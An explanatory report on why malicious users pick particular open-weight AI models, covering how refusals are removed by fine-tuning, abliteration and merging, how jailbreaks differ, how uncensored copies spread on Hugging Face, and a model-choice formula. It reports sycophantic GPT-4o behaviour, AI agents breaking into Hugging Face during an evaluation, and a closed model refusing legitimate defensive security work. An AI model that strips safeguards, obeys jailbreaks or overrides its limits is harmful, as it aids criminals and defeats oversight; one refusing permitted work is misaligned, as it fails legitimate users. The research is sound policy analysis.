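# How malicious users choose among open-weight AI models

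## Open-weight models and how their refusals are removed

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and cut people off. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

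Developers of both open-weight and closed models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a bomb or a phishing email. Other people can undo that training in an open-weight model, and thousands of copies with it undone now circulate on public websites. People who mean harm do not necessarily use those copies. They may choose whichever model refuses least; they may choose by ability, convenience and price, much as everyone else does; or they may mostly stay with closed services and look for ways past the refusals. Their choice depends partly on how easily refusals can be removed and how well the model works afterwards.

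### What a refusal is

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units in an artificial neural network, and training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The weights capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so anyone who has the file has the model. With most open-weight releases, the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data and training code, so the releases are not open source in the usual sense. Some licences, including Meta's for Llama, also restrict what users may do, but a licence is unlikely to stop someone who already plans to commit fraud.

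Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This gives the model broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, this training adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse similar requests.

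Refusal training comes late in a model's development, so it leaves most of the earlier learning in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that further training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them. A model that declines to explain how to make an explosive may well still contain the explanation.

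A developer can instead try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this was more than ten times as effective as safeguards added afterwards at making the model resist learning the material through later training. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI similarly removed cyber-related data from the training of a new model before publishing its weights, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and that nobody yet knows how well the approach suits skills such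 as hacking, where harmful and useful knowledge largely overlap.

Some safeguards are separate from the model's weights. Closed services commonly run filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish such filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

### Why a developer cannot take a model back

Casper and colleagues compare two releases from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site where people publish and download models). If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI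 could have issued a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have changed the copies already on their machines.

A hub can delete a model it hosts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined users look for a copy that someone else saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Monitoring fails for the same reason. The operator of a closed service can check who its customers are, search their requests for signs of abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model can run on a laptop with no internet connection, where its developer cannot see the user's requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers could instead study abuse of comparable closed systems to infer what happens on open ones, or embed a fingerprint in the weights so that altered copies can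 be traced to their source. It concedes that neither method fully makes up for the lost monitoring, and that fingerprints are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

### Three ways to remove a refusal

The first method is fine-tuning, or further training. Training the model on a modest set of examples that contain no refusals makes it refuse less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that training with that many examples took about an hour on a consumer graphics card. The main requirement is skill, since someone has to assemble the examples and manage a training run.

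Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data degrades them, so a hobbyist who adapts a model for an innocent purpose may publish a more permissive one. Developers have tried to harden models against deliberate retraining, with limited success. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on fewer than a hundred examples undid the hardening.

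Closed models share this weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that restricting open weights therefore misses the real problem. The argument has some force, but it doesn't account for the control that a company selling fine-tuning keeps. The company can inspect the training data and shut down the altered model, and no one can do either for a model on a user's own computer.

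The second method, abliteration, edits the model's weights directly, without further training. It is based on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in a range of chat models depends on a single "direction" in the model's internal activity, roughly a pattern that appears when the model is about to refuse. When this pattern is suppressed, the model mostly stops refusing.

Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of how the model operates internally. A free tool then automated the job, reducing it to a single command, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The process can take a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the task once called for a senior data scientist but can now be done with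 a laptop costing about $400.

That price can only apply to small models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says that removing refusals is harder on larger models, although researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on a model with about a trillion parameters. Home hardware cannot run a model that large, with or without its refusals.

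Sources disagree on whether abliteration makes a model worse at other tasks, which matters a good deal to a malicious user choosing a model. Sokhansanj concludes that altered models perform comparably on harmless tasks, so users don't have to give up ability to remove refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* reports measurable losses. In Sokhansanj's experiment, the altered models, whose makers had used several methods, gave nonsense in 2.6 percent of replies and failed outright in 0.6 percent, while the original releases did neither. These results show that altered models seldom break down, but they can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure whether an altered model still writes code or reasons as well as it did before.

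The third method, merging, combines the weights of two or more models into one. If one of them has already lost its refusals, the merged model may lack them too. People mostly merge models to combine their strengths, for example the reasoning ability of one with the permissiveness of another. Merging takes little computing power because it is arithmetic on existing files, but picking models that combine well takes skill.

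Refusal-removed models are altered copies that their makers often call "uncensored", while original releases are models as their developers published them. Researchers compare the two by compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In Sokhansanj's experiment, the rate averaged 80 percent for refusal-removed models and 19 percent for original releases. A permissive model is one with a high compliance rate, and some original releases are fairly permissive too.

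Jailbreaking, unlike refusal removal, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user writes a prompt that draws out an answer the model would normally refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as role-play or as a poem. The model still refuses the next person who asks plainly. Since jailbreaking needs only a prompt, it also works on closed models, including ones more capable than any available for download. Bengio and colleagues report that, by developers' own figures, attackers using prompts of this general kind against models released up to July 2025 succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. But each attempt takes effort, and on a closed service the developer may notice it, block the prompt and ban the account. A model with its refusals removed generally answers the plain question, and nobody else sees the exchange.

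### From release to application

10a Labs, a security research company, traced how one open-weight model had its refusals removed. The model was Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral AI. A commercial AI service paid an established maker of refusal-removed models to produce an altered copy, which the maker did by fine-tuning the model and directly editing its weights.

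Once the copy was on Hugging Face, redistributors, which are accounts that repackage other people's models without altering their behaviour, published 73 further versions of it. Much of their work is making quantized copies, which store each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. At 16 bits per weight, 24 billion weights take up about 48 gigabytes, more than almost any home graphics card can hold, while at 4 bits they take up about 12 gigabytes. Quantization reduces accuracy somewhat, but Sokhansanj judges that quantized models generally remain good enough for most practical purposes.

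The user then needs a local runner, a program that loads the file and handles prompts and answers. One popular runner, Ollama, has its own library of models, so a user or another program can fetch a model by name without visiting the hub.

10a Labs found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used this altered model or the commercial service behind it. They included chatbots, coding assistants and cybersecurity tools, along with at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot first marketed to criminals in 2023. The count combines projects that run the model locally with projects that send requests to the commercial service. The company running the service could refuse those customers, but it has no such control over projects that run the model locally.

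Harmful purpose often enters only at this last step. 10a Labs found that the malicious part of the offensive hacking tools it examined lay in the instructions, the connected software and the interface, and that the developers had not modified the model any further. A redistributor who converts files on request may not know how they are used.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that permissive models dominate may mean that they make up the largest share of altered copies, that people download them most, or that they do the most harm. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

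Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site had more than 6,500 models in July 2026 labeled as having had their safeguards removed. This count measures how active the makers and redistributors are. It can include the same altered model dozens of times, as the Mistral example shows, and it may miss altered models that have no label. Searches also return irrelevant material. For example, 10a Labs discarded about 30 percent of what its keyword searches found on Hugging Face.

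Measuring popularity requires download records, which can lead to the opposite conclusion from a count of models. In Sokhansanj's data, quantized copies made up nearly half of the altered models but only about a tenth of the downloads. Download totals also don't show how many people use a model, and Hugging Face does not publish figures per user. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day adds to the total each day, while a service that downloads it once and offers it to thousands of customers adds one. The records also don't include the purpose of a download, so they can't be used to distinguish a fraudster from a novelist or a security tester.

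Showing that permissive models do the most harm requires tracing harm back to a model through seized computers, malware that calls a model, or criminal services whose underlying model has been identified. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides part of what this requires. It builds on earlier findings that cybercriminals base services on refusal-removed models, and identifies such models on the hubs using the links that fine-tuning, merging and compression leave between models. 10a Labs looked at applications instead, and classified a quarter of the 1,643 projects it found as explicitly malicious. This is a closer measure of harm than a download count, but it relies on an AI model's judgment of what the software is for, and a project with a malicious purpose may never have had a victim.

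The claim about harm also needs a comparison with cases where people used closed models or unaltered open-weight ones. Companies that run closed models can see abuse on their own services and publish reports about it, but abuse of a model on a private computer comes to light when police seize the machine, the software leaves traces in an attack, or the user boasts about it. A count of known cases will therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models, but the count alone doesn't show by how much.

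## Four views of how malicious users choose a model

Few records link harm to a particular model, so people who argue about open-weight models often reason from what a malicious user would want. Some expect most misuse to involve permissive models, some think malicious users choose mainly for capability and convenience, and some think serious offenders mostly use closed models. People who make models with refusals removed tend to add a fourth view, that most of the demand is lawful, which would make a model's popularity poor evidence of misuse. These views overlap, and some people quoted here partly hold two of them.

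### Misuse gathers on the most permissive models

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of the models on Hugging Face that have had their refusals removed, "It's a natural magnet for the bad guys." Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but he worries that a public site offers the finished product to everyone, including people who would never have made one. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, is more concerned about how capable the models are. He told a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, so "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails."

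Adam Hadley, the founder of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, makes a more careful case in *Guardrails Under Test* because he starts from the sceptics' view. Sceptics point out that terrorists have usually favoured technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and they expect AI to make terrorism more efficient without transforming it. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this, but he thinks a capable model with its refusals removed, running on private hardware, fits that description very well. It also leaves no account or log, and no company can withdraw it. He calls it "close to an ideal terrorist technology". In Hadley's account, a model's capability limits how much it can help a terrorist, and its refusals determine how much of that help the terrorist gets.

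This argument is weaker for the largest models, which home hardware cannot run, and the models that fit on a laptop are less capable. A free chatbot is also accessible, cheap and simple. A model with its refusals removed adds compliance and privacy, so the argument depends on terrorists wanting those enough to accept a weaker model. Hadley answers that someone could run a large altered model as an online service from a country with permissive laws. Users would then not need powerful hardware, but they would again need an account and would have to trust whoever ran the service.

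If misuse concentrates on permissive models, malicious users choosing between equally capable models should prefer the one that refuses less, and a developer that trains its models to refuse more should see less misuse of them.

### Refusals are so cheap to remove that ability decides

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, treats refusals as a minor matter. He wrote it about a week after the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Before GLM-5.2, he argues, attackers who wanted an AI agent that could carry out long, multi-step jobs had to use a closed model. They could open fake accounts and talk the model into helping, but the service logged what they did, so if they were discovered later, defenders could read their methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison in which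 a guard can watch any inmate at any time. He thinks this deterred many attackers.

An open-weight model of similar ability removes that drawback. Saxe discusses its refusals in only one sentence: "Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 to say 'yes' to any request should be trivial." Permissive open-weight models had already existed for years, so on his account attackers had lacked a private model that was capable enough.

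In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argues that less capable models are "good enough." "Straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore," he writes. He adds that hackers also benefit from the "ineffective and easy-to-remove guardrails" of open-weight models, and warns against overemphasizing guardrails in general.

This view can hold even if removing safeguards isn't easy for everyone, because one capable person can supply the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, a professional team can do the difficult work and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

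On both this view and Woodward's, many malicious users will end up with a model whose refusals have been removed. The two views differ on whether the original developer's safety training affects which model they choose. If permissiveness attracts misuse, a strict original release should send some malicious users to a laxer competitor. If refusals are trivial to remove, malicious users will choose the strict model whenever it is better, and either alter it or find a copy that someone else has altered. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) supports the second possibility with a small experiment in which the original model's strictness made no apparent difference after abliteration.

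Something can be easy for researchers and still be rare among criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) make this reasonable objection to laboratory studies of jailbreaking in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They compare such studies to work on Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals hardly ever use it because older, simpler methods are enough. The comparison is less persuasive for refusal removal, since a criminal can download a model with its refusals already removed. It is more persuasive for running a large model privately, which still takes money and some skill.

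One reader of Saxe's post raised much the same doubt, writing that capable open-weight models had existed for some time but had not become as popular with malicious users as Anthropic's Claude Code. The reader suggested that this was because large models are hard to set up, and renting one from a hosting company brings back the risk of being monitored.

### Serious offenders mostly use closed models

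Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable expertise and computing power to run. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports that criminals "struggle to develop custom models and instead rely on mature models", and that at least one product advertised as a private, purpose-built criminal AI actually ran on commercial models.

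Hughes and colleagues explain why one might expect this. They treat cybercrime groups as small technology start-ups with unusually bad prospects. These groups have no research budget or outside investors, the police may shut them down, and rivals may rob them. They rarely invent technology but are good at adapting mature products, and much of what they need help with is ordinary work such as administration, customer service and generic programming. A mainstream chatbot does this work well, and most of it gives no grounds for refusal. The researchers studied posts from crime forums and found that most adoption was of mainstream products.

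Much lawful security work looks the same as the work a closed model ought to refuse, which helps offenders. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for software flaws for a living. Uren argues more broadly, from the case of a hacker who met very little resistance from two closed models, that nobody can tell legitimate security testing from crime without knowing who the user is.

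Stolen and disposable accounts deal with the risk that worries Saxe. An attacker who can replace an account within minutes has little to fear from losing one. Some of the hackers in Biasini's research appeared to be using accounts that belonged to companies they had compromised, so those companies would get the bill and the initial suspicion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May edition described an emerging trade in tools that give attackers anonymous, large-scale access to premium models.

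The weakness of this view is that most people who hold it see far more of closed models than of private ones. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* makes clear that even Biasini's findings come from logs that cloud-based AI tools leave on a user's machine. Yet one hacker in those logs gave up on a model that refused and turned to an uncensored one.

Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by studying what people write on crime forums. They deliberately leave out organised crime groups and state hackers, so their work is good evidence about ordinary cybercriminals but weaker evidence about the most serious offenders. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major phenomenon, which is a reason for some caution about Kurtz, Walton and Biasini, although the three disagree about which models to worry about.

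### Most people who want refusal-removed models have lawful reasons

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed the free tool that automated abliteration, and he objects to the idea that a model without refusals is meant for crime. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. In an interview with NPR, he compared AI models to search engines and said that criminals' use of them was "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also argues that a handful of companies now decide what a model may discuss, and he fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. Someone who agrees with him may download a model without refusals on principle and never ask it anything illegal.

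People less sympathetic to the project accept part of this. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police may use them to simulate possible attacks. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

Security teams have the clearest need for a model that refuses less. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), its first choice, Anthropic's Opus, refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* cites the incident as an example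 of what it calls the "safety penalty", the growing tendency of safeguards to block legitimate defensive work. The incident shows that a lawful user may want a model that refuses less, but not that lawful users need one that never refuses, since an ordinary open-weight release may have been enough.

Weidmann's argument is about what one can infer from popularity, so it is compatible with any of the other three views. Nearly all of a model's downloads could come from lawful users even if most criminals who use open-weight models choose it.

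### A formula for comparing the choices

A simple formula makes it easier to see what these people disagree about. It is only an aid to exposition, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose a malicious user has one task in mind and gives each available model a score:

Score = a × q × V − k − d

Here *a* is the chance that the model complies, *q* is the chance that it can do the task if it complies, and *V* is the value of success to the user. Their product is the expected gain. The user subtracts *k*, the cost of getting and running the model, and *d*, the expected loss from detection. For example, if there is a one percent chance that the provider's monitoring will lead to a loss of 1,000 for the user, *d* is 10. Removing refusals costs a further *R*, raises *a*, and may lower *q*.

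Detection here means detection through the model's provider. A bank or a victim may also catch a fraudster, but this can happen with any model, so it doesn't affect the choice. The example therefore sets *d* at zero for models the user runs privately. It sets *V* at 100.

| Choice | a | q | k | d | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, permissive open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
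| Strong, strict open-weight model as released | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The same strong model with refusals removed | 0.8 | 0.55 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| Closed model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

If nobody could alter a model, the weak permissive one would score highest, at 22 (0.9 × 0.3 × 100, less 5), and misuse would concentrate on permissive models. If removal subtracts only 2 points, the strong model goes from last place to first, with 37, because it complies four times as often and loses little of its ability. But if removal subtracts 20 points, the altered model's score falls to 19 and the weak permissive model wins again. So two people who agree on how malicious users choose can still disagree about which model they will use, because they assign different penalties to removal.

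The formula assumes that the user knows *a* and *q*, but in practice hackers rely on reputation. Walton says that they regularly compare models and trade jailbreaks on their forums. The formula also assumes that the user picks only one model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) more realistically assumes that a malicious user will have both a weak open-weight model without safeguards and a strong closed model with them. Such a user could send innocent-looking tasks to the closed model and do the rest privately with the open-weight one, so each model would account for part of the harm.

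No one has good values to put into it, either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal analysis of whether holding back open weights slows attackers more than defenders, lists six unmeasured quantities that its own model needs. There is evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and what developers charge for them, but not on what a particular kind of attacker pays for access or how long that attacker takes to switch models.

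### Where the views part

**The effort of removal.** In the example, the user prefers the altered strong model when *R* is below 17 and the weak permissive model when it is above. *R* depends a great deal on the user. It may be prohibitive for someone with no technical skill and close to zero for a professional. Anyone who downloads a ready-made copy avoids almost all of the effort and only has to find the copy. Woodward's concern about public hubs makes most sense in these terms, because free distribution gives unskilled users the low *R* that determined criminals already had.

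The limit also rises with the value of the crime. With these numbers it is 0.17 × *V*, so a user who stands to gain 1,000 would accept a removal cost of up to 170. If *V* is 10, every choice in the table has a negative score and the user does better without AI. Hughes and colleagues found something similar on crime forums, where beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers profile possible attackers by their attributes before releasing a model. In the formula, that would mean separate values for a bored teenager, a fraud gang and a state agency.

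Removal may also damage the model, but in the example the damage would have to be severe to change the user's choice. The strong model starts with a *q* of 0.6, and the user would still prefer the altered version until *q* fell to about 0.36, a loss of two-fifths of its ability. Modest losses could matter more when two models start out close.

**The risk of detection.** Saxe believes that *d* is large for closed models. Those who think offenders mostly use closed models have to believe that *d* is small, or that offenders have found ways to make it small. If *d* falls from 10 to zero, the closed model's score rises to 25, which is higher than the weak permissive model's score but still lower than the altered strong model's. To overtake the altered model, the closed model must comply more often, with *a* above about 0.54 when *d* is 10, or above about 0.43 when *d* is zero.

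If a closed model accepts most malicious requests that come with a simple, plausible pretext, its greater ability makes it the best choice even at some risk. Repeated attempts also help the user, but they give the provider more chances to notice, so *a* and *d* tend to rise together. A stolen account weakens that link, but the user has to steal or buy it, which raises *k*.

**How much ability matters.** The importance of ability probably depends more on the task than on the user. On an easy task, such as writing a short fraudulent message, the weak permissive model might succeed 90 percent of the time and the altered strong model 95 percent. With everything else unchanged, the weak model scores 76 and the strong one 69, because extra ability adds little when both models can do the job. On a very hard task, *q* might be 0.02 for the weak model, 0.2 for the altered strong model and 0.8 for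 the closed one. The scores are then about −3, 9 and 12, so the closed model scores highest despite its refusals and monitoring.

The same person might therefore use a permissive model for one job and a closed model for another. Hadley and Saxe could each be right about the crimes they study. Hadley writes mainly about terrorism and radicalisation, for which a small private model may be good enough, while Saxe writes about long, complicated intrusions.

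The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is also shrinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that leading open-weight models now perform about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In tests during 2025, the lag was six to ten months. These figures are for the largest open-weight models, which an organised group can use if it can pay for a server or for access to someone else's. An individual limited to home hardware faces a wider gap because they have to use smaller models.

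**Who the downloaders are.** The formula describes a malicious user, but most people who download a model are not malicious. Estimating misuse from a download count therefore requires multiplying by the share of downloaders who mean harm. For example, a refusal-removed model might have 100,000 users, 2 percent of them malicious, while its original release has 2 million users, 0.2 percent of them malicious. The altered model has ten times the concentration of malicious users, which is what Woodward means by a magnet, though 98 percent of its users are lawful, as Weidmann would expect. The original release still has more malicious users in total, 4,000 against 2,000.

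A small change in the shares would reverse that last result. If 5 percent of the altered model's users were malicious, it would have 5,000 malicious users, even though 95 percent of its users would still be lawful. Hardly anyone disputes that most users are lawful, so the useful evidence would be an estimate of the malicious share precise enough to distinguish 2 percent from 5 percent.

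## Who makes and copies refusal-removed models

How much a model's refusals matter depends partly on how many ready-made copies without them are available. In September 2026, 10a Labs published the most detailed count of these copies, covering Hugging Face and GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026.

### How 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label refusal-removed models, some in Chinese and Japanese. It also went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for altering many models. Together, these searches found 17,727 repositories, which are pages that hold a model's files or sometimes several versions of the same model.

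OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the repositories into five classes.

| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original alterations, whose makers removed or weakened the refusals | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions, which repackage a model someone else altered | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| False results | 5,367 |

Without the false results, 12,360 repositories remain. Only 28 percent of them are original alterations, and some of these start from the same model, since two people's alterations of the same Llama release are counted separately.

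10a Labs used GPT-5 as the only judge and did not check its decisions against a human's, so it could not measure precision (the share of the 12,360 models that belong in the count) or recall (the share of all such models that the search found). In a check for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7 percent of 300 model answers when both judged whether the model had complied. But judging an answer is probably easier than working out from a repository how somebody changed a model.

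Two other counts suggest that keyword searches miss many models. Sokhansanj searched with a keyword list broad enough to include "roleplay" and had found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. Lin and colleagues followed the links between models instead and identified 11,000, according to 10a Labs. Their paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, was published a month before Sokhansanj stopped collecting. The studies define their subject differently, and Lin and colleagues' method extrapolates from a small set of known examples, so some of the extra models may be misidentified. If most are real, 10a Labs' total is probably too low.

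The search also left out other model hubs, such as China's ModelScope, along with private repositories and models that people host themselves.

### Many makers and a few copiers

At least 1,055 accounts made the original alterations, and 61 percent of them published only one. Just 22 accounts made 31 percent of the alterations. That share may be somewhat inflated, because 10a Labs collected the whole output of 15 prolific accounts but found other accounts' models only if they matched its search terms.

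One prolific maker has fine-tuned models on examples without refusals since January 2024. Another used the automated removal tool to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. A third, who made 192 alterations, works mostly on Chinese models.

Copying refusal-removed models is largely separate from making them. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the makers also redistribute. Redistributors take what makers have published, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

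Three redistributors published 52 percent of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest published 2,905, or 36 percent. It describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated process and takes requests in public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. The second published 936 copies and picked models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Its account has since disappeared from the hub. The third published 364 and says it belongs to the same team as the largest. If so, a single team published 40 percent of the copies.

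It is harder to establish whether these accounts mean to spread refusal-removed models. 10a Labs reports that such models make up 80 percent of the largest redistributor's output, 74 percent of the second's and 6 percent of the third's. But the third has published more than 26,000 models, and its 364 refusal-removed models are about 1.4 percent of that. The 6 percent must therefore be a share of only part of the account's output, and the 80 percent for the largest may be too. An account that converts whatever people request would end up with many refusal-removed models because people ask for them.

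The same division of labour exists across the hub. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads of all models. They attribute the groups' rise to the growing size of models, which ordinary users can run only after someone has compressed them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the relations among 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of their examples, a business-oriented model from IBM, had 18 direct derivatives, 13 of which were quantized copies. So when a few groups make a large number of copies, that is not in itself a sign of organised misuse.

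The number of copies also varies widely between models. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 models altered by the maker who favours Chinese ones, more than nine for each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. A count of repositories therefore depends heavily on whose models redistributors copy.

### Before and after the automated tool

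The automated removal tool appeared in November 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, or 55.5 percent of that month's new alterations. Makers published about 89 new alterations a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. More than two-fifths of all the original alterations in the study date from those four and a half months.

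The number of makers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Slightly under half of the people who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning. The tool's users made an average of 4.6 models each, while fine-tuners made 2.1 and people who used the older, manual way of editing weights made 3.5.

The tool appears to account for about three-quarters of the increase, based on 10a Labs' figures. Alterations made with it were 54 percent of the new ones in early 2026. If that share held throughout, the tool produced about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155, well above the old average of 89, came from other methods or from methods that 10a Labs couldn't identify.

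The true share could be higher or lower. The method is unknown for a fifth of the original alterations, and for another 17 percent it is known only to be some form of abliteration. Some of these may have been made with the tool. But some people who used the tool would have altered a model by hand without it, so not every model made with it adds to the total.

Other things changed at about the same time:

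- People were using open-weight models much more. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading ones and found that cumulative downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. More users probably means more people who want to alter a model, with or without a new tool.
- Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, near the end of 10a Labs' window. Sokhansanj had found that earlier waves of alteration tended to follow major releases, and that the growth slowed in 2025 as fewer notable models appeared.
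- Altered models may have become easier to find. By July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, some of them were tagged with the tool's name. A search by keyword will find a model with such a tag, but it may miss one that somebody altered by hand and didn't label.

The old average is also a poor baseline because the monthly number was rising during the nearly two years it covers. Comparing against the summer and early autumn of 2025 would be fairer and might well show a smaller jump.

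The best evidence that the tool mattered is how suddenly its models appeared. In November 2025, makers published about 106 models altered by other or unknown methods, close to the earlier average, plus 132 altered with the tool. None of the slower changes explains such a jump within a month. Counts from the hub also fit a large increase, but they are too far apart in time to show when it happened. NPR reported in May 2026 that the hub listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

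The increase probably mattered less to malicious users than one might expect from its size. At 89 a month, makers had already published nearly 2,000 alterations by the end of October 2025, so someone looking for an altered version of a popular small model had plenty to choose from. The tool mainly helps with less popular models and with new ones that nobody has altered yet.

### Which original models people alter

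In 10a Labs' data, 57 percent of the altered models derive from Western originals and 38 percent from Chinese ones. The rest come from elsewhere or have no identifiable source. Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western group, followed by Google's Gemma and Mistral AI's models. Alibaba's Qwen makes up 80 percent of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen therefore each account for about 30 percent of the total.

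Chinese originals rose from 1 percent of new repositories in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since ranged between 43 and 51 percent.

10a Labs thinks that makers alter Qwen mainly because it is so widespread, though their choice could also be read as a search for laxer models. It cites differences among the most prolific makers. One takes 61 percent of its original models from Chinese families, while two others take 83 percent and 69 percent from Western ones. This is rather weak evidence, because it shows only that the leading makers don't share a preference for Chinese models. Hundreds of smaller makers could still have one.

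Makers of refusal-removed models appear to start from Chinese models less often than other people who adapt models do. If they were seeking out Chinese models for their permissiveness, they should use them more often than others do.

| Period | Chinese share of new refusal-removed models | Chinese share of all new adapted models |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | 1% (first quarter of 2024) | 10% (November 2023) |
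| Mid-2025 | 55% (second quarter) | 63% (September) |
| Since then | 43–51% | 70% (February 2026) |

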